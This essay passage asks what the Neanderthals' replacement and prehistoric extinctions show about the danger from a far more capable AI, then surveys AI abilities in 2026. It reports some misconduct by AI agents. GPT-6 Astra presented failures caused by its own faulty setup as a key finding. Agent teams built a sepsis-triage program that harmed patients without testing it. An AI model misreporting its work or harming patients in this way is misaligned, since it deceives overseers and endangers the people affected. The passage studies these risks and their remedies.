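A third hypothesis is that other factors can outweigh a small lead in intelligence but not a large one. This is the argument of an online reply to Richards and colleagues, who had denied that superior intelligence is the key factor in extinctions. According to the reply, intelligence has indeed usually not decided which species survive, since the gaps were too small to outweigh other strengths, and people are the exception because their lead over other animals is so wide.

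The reply uses the example of rhinos. People are much weaker than rhinos but have hunted them almost to extinction, without malice, because some people wanted the horns. They could do this because they made weapons, worked out how to track the animals and built vehicles to follow them. The reply suggests that they probably couldn't have done it if they had been only 5 percent, 100 percent or even 500 percent more intelligent than rhinos. Those percentages only express an intuition, but it is a reasonable one, because a rhino could still trample a slightly cleverer animal that had no weapons.

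A small lead can look useless even if every SD of intelligence helps as much as the one before. Suppose the less intelligent side has such strong advantages in size, numbers or position that it starts as a 100-to-1 favourite, and that each SD of lead multiplies the abler side's odds by five:

| Lead in intelligence | Chance that the abler side prevails |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 0.5 SD | 2% |
| 2 SD | 20% |
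| 5 SD | 97% |

A lead of 5 standard deviations in intelligence would matter a great deal, even though anyone who had seen only leads of half a standard deviation would conclude that intelligence hardly matters.

A small cognitive lead also makes little difference to the outcome when conditions already favour the abler side. In Kolodny and Feldman's neutral model, *Homo sapiens* has about a 90 percent chance of replacing the Neanderthals if Africa holds three times as many bands as Europe. If each SD of cognitive lead multiplies the odds by five, a lead of half an SD raises that chance only to 95 percent. But a lead of 5 SD could overturn very bad odds.

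Adding this third hypothesis to the Bayesian example makes the Neanderthal evidence matter even less. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three views: even small leads are powerful, only large leads are powerful, and neither is. If Homo sapiens had a small real edge, the chance of their replacing Neanderthals is 80 percent on the first view and 50 percent on the other two. Learning that the replacement happened raises the probability of the first view from 33 to 44 percent and lowers each of the others to 28. The first two views both imply that a large lead is powerful, and their combined probability rises only from 67 to 72 percent. Most of that confidence was already in the starting assumptions, so it has to rest on other evidence.

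### The possibility of a threshold

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online post, offers a different reason to separate small gaps from large ones. People often compare the gap between superhuman AI and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The post looks instead at other animals of unequal intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they do not control the leopards' future, and leopards quite often kill them. The author, who disclaims expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area wipes out its enemies or runs the local ecosystem.

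The author concludes that humans dominate chimpanzees because of some difference in kind. On this view, animals that have crossed such a divide beat those that haven't, and differences in intelligence between animals on the same side matter much less. AI might cross another divide that humans have not. The author considers that an open question and had seen no good reason to be 90 percent confident of it.

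Commenters disagreed about what the divide was. One suggested the ability to make better weapons than other animals have, and said bows and arrows would be enough. Another put shelter and stored food first, and several chose the ability to build up knowledge over generations. Neanderthals had spears, fire and skills such as making birch glue, so on most of these accounts they had already crossed the divide. In that case, both populations had crossed it when Homo sapiens replaced Neanderthals, so the replacement can't show what happens when only one has.

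A small gap can also be decisive if a threshold falls between two otherwise similar populations. In the model by Wakano and colleagues, a slight improvement in learning tripled the population of a valley that was already close to a tipping point. If *Homo sapiens* crossed such a threshold and the Neanderthals narrowly missed it, the small gap would have mattered because of where it fell, and a gap of the same size elsewhere might have done nothing. The threshold view therefore supports neither a general rule that small gaps are harmless nor one that they are dangerous.

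The threshold view also rests on very little evidence. One commenter pointed out that humans are the only species that combines high intelligence with large organised groups, so there is only one example of a species past the threshold. One example is not enough to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but steady rise.

Another commenter on the same post doubted that greater intelligence wins every kind of contest, however wide the gap. Chess and Go reward the better player because one side's gain is the other's loss. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves both may die. A driver who visibly commits to going straight forces a rational opponent to swerve, even a cleverer one. In 1973, the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a game of this kind to explain why animals often settle disputes without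 a serious fight. The objection is fair, but a cleverer party can often commit first or stay out of the contest, and the Neanderthals may have lost their land without many direct confrontations.

### Humans and the great apes

The most commonly cited example of a wide cognitive gap is the one between humans and chimpanzees. Humans now decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, but the two species differ in numbers, language and accumulated technology as well as intelligence. That power reflects the combined effect of these differences, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of it would remain if intelligence were the only one.

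People's effect on other species has grown enormously over time while their inborn abilities have probably changed little, which helps to separate the role of intelligence from other causes. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* estimates that mammals are now going extinct about 1,700 times as fast as at the beginning of the Late Pleistocene, some 129,000 years ago. The 351 mammal extinctions since then would have taken about 1.75 million years at the original rate, compared with about 810 years at today's.

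The rate rose in four steps. The first came between 64,000 and 32,000 years ago, the second between 16,000 and 9,500 years ago, the third within the last 2,300 years, and the fourth in the nineteenth or early twentieth century. A change in human brains might have contributed to the first step, but it is very unlikely to have caused the last two.

The same delay occurred on islands. *No evidence for widespread island extinctions after Pleistocene hominin arrival* examines the archaeological and fossil records of every island where hominins are known to have lived during the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. It finds no general link between their arrival and extinctions. Humans visibly transformed island life only later, when their technology, numbers and behaviour changed, even though the island animals had been far less intelligent than the newcomers from the start.

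A wide gap in intelligence did not by itself make people dangerous to every species they met. The gap may still have mattered, because its effects may have been slow to appear. A biologist who saw people living beside an island's animals 40,000 years ago would have been wrong to conclude that the animals were safe.

### Humans and large mammals

Large mammals offer many more cases than the apes. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating mammal that weighed at least a tonne and lived within roughly the last 129,000 years. Only 11 survived to the year 1000. Large animals died out mostly 60,000 to 40,000 years ago in Australia and New Guinea, from about 20,000 to 15,000 years ago in the Americas, and about 600 years ago in New Zealand. Where no earlier hominin had lived, well-dated extinctions always happened around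 or after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*.

Svenning and colleagues also doubt that climate was the main cause, because extinctions in earlier ice ages were not concentrated among large animals. *Extinction of eastern Sahul megafauna coincides with sustained environmental deterioration*, however, connects the losses in eastern Sahul, part of the landmass that once joined Australia and New Guinea, with a worsening environment. It also notes that nobody has found a site there where people killed or butchered the animals. The evidence that people caused the extinctions is therefore weaker in Australia than in the Americas, where archaeologists have found many kill sites.

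If people did cause most of these extinctions, a wide intelligence gap was often disastrous for the less intelligent species. But the size of the gap doesn't explain which species died out. Very few mammals weighing between 1 and 9 kilograms disappeared, although people surpassed rabbits in intelligence by at least as much as they surpassed mammoths. Large animals breed slowly, so even light hunting can outpace their births. If a herd can grow by at most 5 percent a year and hunters take 6 percent, it halves in about 70 years. A rabbit population could easily replace the same losses.

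Neanderthals hunted big game too. Svenning and colleagues note that earlier humans were capable hunters of large animals but, with some possible exceptions, did not cause losses on the same scale as *Homo sapiens*. They suggest that *Homo sapiens* did more damage because of its denser populations and its culture. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* had similar minds, and both were far more intelligent than mammoths, so a wide gap in intelligence was not enough on its own to cause losses on that scale. The difference came either from a small further gain in intelligence or from denser populations and culture. The disappearance of the Neanderthals leaves the same two explanations open, and the loss of the mammoths can't help us choose between them.

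Genetic evidence from 139 surviving species of large mammal shows that more than 90 percent of them also declined strongly in prehistory. Counting only extinctions would miss these declines, just as counting only human survivors would miss most of what people might lose to a more powerful AI.

### Cases in which the gap itself varied

The best evidence of how outcomes change with the size of a cognitive gap would come from cases where only the gap varied. No such case exists, but two studies come closer than the Neanderthal case does.

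Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared the brains of 291 living mammal species with those of 50 extinct ones. If intelligence protects a species from people or from a changing climate, the survivors should have larger brains for their size, and they do. Their brains were 83 percent larger than those of extinct species of similar weight, 53 percent larger after adjusting for the broad group each species belonged to, and 14 percent larger after adjusting for the whole family tree.

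Body size was still the most important factor. Adding brain size to a model that already included body size and ancestry raised the variation explained only from 81 to 84 percent, though the improvement was statistically clear. Geography also complicates the result, because the mammals with the smallest brains, such as giant sloths and giant marsupials, lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals also had no experience of human hunters. Dembitzer and colleagues' result modestly supports the idea that a narrower gap helps the weaker side, but brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence across such different animals.

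In the other study, the stronger side varied. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) used fossils of 88 carnivore species from the last four million years. Over that time, average hominin brain volume grew from under 500 to about 1,500 cubic centimetres. Large carnivores went extinct faster as hominin brains grew, while the rate for small carnivores did not change. Rainfall and temperature did not explain the pattern. The team suspects that early hominins drove predators away from their kills and later took more of the prey by hunting. This case is closer to the worry about AI than the mammoth case is, because hominins and large carnivores wanted the same meat.

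Faurby and colleagues also tested a form of the threshold view. They built models in which brain size mattered only after a certain date, such as when hominins developed efficient hunting. These models fitted worse than one in which brain size mattered throughout, although the evidence against the best of them was only moderate. If the result is right, even small-brained hominins had some effect on their rivals, and the effect grew steadily.

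But forests shrank over the same period, and forest cover predicted the extinctions about as well as brain size did. The two changed so closely together that the team could not separate their effects using the fossils alone. So they also looked at where large carnivores live in Africa today and at North America, where the share of large carnivores did not fall. Neither comparison suggested that vegetation was responsible.

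Faith, Rowan and colleagues (2020) reject this whole line of research in *The uncertain case for human-driven extinctions prior to Homo sapiens*. They conclude that claims about extinctions caused by early hominins rely on problematic analysis and become much weaker once long-term environmental change is considered. Their criticism is hard to dismiss, because hominin brains, tools and probably numbers all increased together, which makes four million years in one region closer to one comparison than to dozens. The study of that period covers a range of brain sizes, which the Neanderthal case lacks, but it cannot separate the effect of brain size from the effects of tools and numbers.

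Freitas-Groff tried to turn cases of this kind into a starting probability for AI. He treated humans as a "newly superintelligent species" and estimated the share of other species that its arrival drives extinct within fifty years. His figures range from 0 to 67 percent, depending on which animals he counted and how much he allowed for humans being exceptional. The weighted average is 6.7 percent, but a geometric mean, which gives much less influence to the highest figures, is about 0.5 percent. He cautions that the biological causes of extinction may not apply to AI, and that AI may differ in kind from any intelligent species.

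The spread of his figures is more useful than the averages. Wide gaps have led to very different results, so the width of the gap alone is a poor guide. The spread also supports the more cautious claim that a species with a wide lead can destroy many others. The Neanderthal case can't establish that claim, and a sceptic who dismisses it still has to account for the extinction of the mammoths.

### Doubts about the room above human intelligence

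This matters for AI only if AI can get far ahead of people. Some people argue that it can by pointing out that humans build computers and send spacecraft to other planets, while animals do neither. They reason that intelligence must vary over a very wide range, and that it would be surprising if humans happened to be at the top.

One writer questions this inference because humans also have complex language, which lets them share ideas and keep what earlier generations learned. If humans alone have an inborn capacity for language, and they are otherwise about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, those two differences might be enough to explain everything people have built. But gaining language can happen only once, like the step from zero to one that Vinding describes. AI might then produce geniuses without producing minds that people could never understand.

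The writer mentions children who grew up among animals and who, as far as the writer knows, were not obviously much better than animals at solving problems. This fits the view that people need training to use their intelligence, but it is weak evidence because such children have usually suffered severe neglect, which can damage anyone's development. It also doesn't show that people's intelligence is small, since the same training doesn't teach a chimpanzee physics.

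It is also doubtful that language can be separated from intelligence. The brain produces language, and a monkey with a perfect means of communication probably still could not learn calculus. Another objection is that humans are probably near the bottom of the range of minds that can build a technological civilisation. If a much less intelligent hominin could have built one, one would have done so earlier. Nothing in evolution would have made it stop at the highest possible level of intelligence, and humans began to transform the planet almost as soon as they could.

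Board games provide a more direct test. In most of them, programs went quickly from playing worse than people to playing far better, with no sign of a ceiling at the level of the best human players. Games have fixed rules and clear winners, so they don't prove that there is as much room to surpass people in politics or war. But they do show that people can become highly skilled at something and still be far from the limit of what is possible. The writer who raised the doubt considered it only a reason for some uncertainty, and still expected unchecked AI systems to end up with most of the power on Earth because of other advantages, such as being easy to copy.

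If there were little room above human intelligence, the Neanderthal case would become more relevant. People usually set the case aside because the gap between Neanderthals and Homo sapiens was tiny, while the gap between humans and AI would be vast. If AI could be only 1 or 2 SD better than the most capable people, the two gaps would be more alike, and the comparison would require less extrapolation. Anyone reassured by a low limit on intelligence would then have to take more seriously the possibility that a small edge was enough to replace the Neanderthals.

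## How the gap between AI and humans differs from the gap between hominins

A single figure in standard deviations can roughly describe the gap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*, because both were humans with similar brains. The AI of late 2026 is far ahead of every person at some tasks and behind ordinary professionals at others. Engineers can also copy an AI exactly and run many copies at once, which was not possible with any hominin.

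Some of these differences make the Neanderthal case a stronger warning, because they give AI an advantage that *Homo sapiens* never had over the Neanderthals, while others weaken the warning because they give people a protection that the Neanderthals lacked.

### What AI could and couldn't do in late 2026

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its main proof library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification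 of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models also solved two open problems in black hole physics.

AI does less well at ordinary paid work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, which are programs that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own, real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on its high-effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the three other models with a score in that comparison got between 18 and 21 percent.

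That is still a very fast rise. The best agent scored only 2.5 percent when the index began in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The rise may be so fast partly because one bad mistake can spoil a project with many steps. For a ten-step project, raising an agent's success rate on each step from 69 to 91.5 percent raises its chance of completing the project from about 2.5 to 41 percent.

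The models are also weak at judging what matters in research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

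*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful research assistant would probably have noticed the faulty setup.

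People who use the newest models describe the same pattern. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but well behind in some areas. His assessment doesn't cover physical work, dealing with people or most whole jobs.

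AI's current weaknesses may not last. Epoch AI has models play a board game eight times for practice and then twice for a score. In its first analysis, the models didn't improve with practice. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched top players.

### Why a single SD figure doesn't fit

It is possible to calculate a gap in SD from the Remote Labor Index. If the quality of AI and professional work followed two bell curves with the same spread, the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well would show how far apart the averages were:

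| Date | Best agent's score | Implied gap behind the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 2.8 SD |
| July 2026 | 16.1% | 1.4 SD |
| November 2026 | 41.3% | 0.3 SD |

By this measure, AI gained 2.5 SD on humans in 13 months, so an estimate of the gap between them can be out of date within months. The gap between Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* may have changed over tens of thousands of years, but nothing suggests it changed nearly as fast.

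The last row could also mislead readers into picturing an agent that does every project slightly worse than a professional. An agent that did 41 percent of the projects superbly and failed completely at the rest would get the same score. The method gives no figure for the Riemann hypothesis because nobody had proved it in 167 years, so there is no spread of human results to measure against.

Averaging across tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on how much each task counts. Suppose an AI is 5 SD ahead of professionals in mathematics, 0.3 SD behind in freelance projects and 1 SD behind in research judgement. If the three count equally, it is 1.2 SD ahead on average. If mathematics counts for 10 percent and the others for 45 percent each, it is slightly behind. The weights matter less when comparing people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to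 do well on others.

A single score can mislead even when it compares one AI with another. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of capability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Fable 5.1 leads on software by 167 to 164. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, are roughly level on the index, yet Hong found Fable 5.2 ahead by 17 percentage points on Epoch's own work.

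None of these models is yet superhuman AI in the sense that both arguments need. While AI remains uneven, the comparison with *Homo sapiens* is weaker, because an AI with poor judgement has to rely on people's judgement, whereas *Homo sapiens* didn't have to rely on that of Neanderthals. But a single skill can decide a contest, so an AI that broke into computer systems better than anyone could defend them would be dangerous even if it was bad at drawing charts.

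### Copying, speed and numbers

The danger people would face from AI depends on the number of agents and the knowledge they share, as well as the ability of each one. Numbers and shared knowledge also matter in group-level explanations of the Neanderthals' disappearance, and the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much they can add to individual ability.

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected to need years to rewrite it in a form that a computer could check. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days in 2026. The agents were checking known mathematics, not making a new discovery, and they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 smaller theorems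 along the way. A researcher only occasionally told them what to do next.

The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that mapped which theorems depended on which others. Each agent could see what still needed proof, and a plain-language description of every theorem helped it find and reuse the others' work. Building on each other's results in this way is close to cumulative culture, and it took the agents less than two weeks.

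AI differs most from any hominin group in how it passes on skills. A trained AI model is a computer file that can be copied exactly, so the copying loss *α* in Henrich's model is zero. The number of learners needed to maintain a skill is then 0.56, so a single copy is enough. A group of AI systems therefore can't lose a skill by becoming too small, as the Tasmanians may have done.

That applies only to what is already in the file. What an agent finds out while working has to reach the others through messages or shared documents, and the failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem show that much can get lost on the way. Identical copies also tend to miss the same faults. If three people each have an independent 10 percent chance of missing a fault, all three will miss it once in a thousand times, whereas three copies with the same 10 percent chance that always make the same mistakes will all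 miss it once in ten.

The number of AI agents can also grow much faster than any human population. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof two months after Anthropic published the first version. If the original team had 50 agents, that is a twentyfold increase. A human population growing by 3 percent per generation would take about 2,900 years to grow that much.

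But people decide how many agents to run, whereas the Neanderthals had no comparable way to limit the number of *Homo sapiens*. Each agent also needs chips and electricity. The first Fermat proof took about six billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), which would cost about $240,000 at Anthropic's standard price for output from Fable 5.2.

AI systems are also working faster. Anthropic reports that its newer models formalised the Fermat proof in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than an earlier model on a test of everyday computer tasks, and took roughly 40 minutes per task instead of 75. As far as anyone knows, *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals thought at about the same speed, so the Neanderthal case can't show what happens when one side gets through years of work in days. Speed and exact copying both strengthen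 the warning, because they would add to any lead an AI had in ability.

### Who takes responsibility in a team of agents

Working in a team can make agents less safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine agents, with one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

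No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the average would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money, and teams put less weight on lives than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The difference was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two.

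Srinivasan and colleagues found in the agents' transcripts that agents in teams less often tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients or tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference in safety. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and people show it too, for example when each bystander at an accident assumes someone else will call for help.

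The second task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the difference less well. So more capable models don't reliably make teams safer or less safe. All five models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models might behave differently.

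These results count against the idea of AI as a single disciplined force, but they aren't reassuring. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that the teams did better at business goals but followed the ethical standards in their training less closely. In the sepsis task, each agent did its own part, and their combined work caused harm without any agent needing to want patients to die. *Homo sapiens* could likewise have displaced the Neanderthals without any group intending it.

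The comparison is weaker because people could correct the teams, whereas Neanderthals had no obvious way to redesign the customs of *Homo sapiens*. Srinivasan and colleagues put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and had the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Together these measures brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent. A group chat and mutual review did not reliably do this.

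AI agents also depend on people for much of their organisation. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), they work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must cooperate over a long time as equals with separate goals and nobody in charge. Bands of *Homo sapiens* hunters routinely cooperated this way, so in this respect they were ahead of the AI of 2026.

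### Whether capability becomes power

Tegmark asked people to think of superintelligence as a new species. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming its rivals. If they are right, comparing AI with hominins is a mistake, however large the gap in ability becomes.

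Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than capability, will limit how fast society is transformed. They reject the view that superintelligence will remove such limits, which they call technological determinism and find among both AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. Their argument concerns the hospitals, companies and regulators through which any ability has to act, whereas LeCun's claim that intelligence is not dominance was about motives.

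In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug needs two years of discovery and eight years of trials and approval. An AI that made discovery instantaneous would cut the total only from ten years to eight, however intelligent it was.

However, AI could also take over the institutions' work. If five of those eight years went on recruiting patients, paperwork and official review, and AI did all of that in one, the total would fall to four years. The other three would still be needed to see how patients fared, which no amount of intelligence can shorten. Anthropic expects some institutions to become mixtures of people and AI, and others to become "agent-only" where agents are faster or cheaper, which would remove the people who now slow the work down.

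Epoch's experience supports both sides. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact has lagged behind its test scores because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets 65 percent of a standard. But they dropped one simple charting task from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Epoch's staff chose to hand it over once the AI was good enough.

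Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents produced, which fits the weak judgement that Epoch found. The Remote Labor Index is a partial counterexample. People judge its results because computers can't mark work such as animations and building plans, yet the best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

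Kapoor and colleagues argue persuasively that AI will bring change slowly, but a slow pace doesn't settle who ends up with power. The replacement of the Neanderthals took thousands of years, and that did not save them. Slow change helps people only if they use the time, and they are much better placed to do so than the Neanderthals were. No Neanderthal could have noticed a decline of a few percent per generation, while people measure AI's progress every month and have governments that can act on it. Kapoor and colleagues want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which is easier while people still run the institutions.
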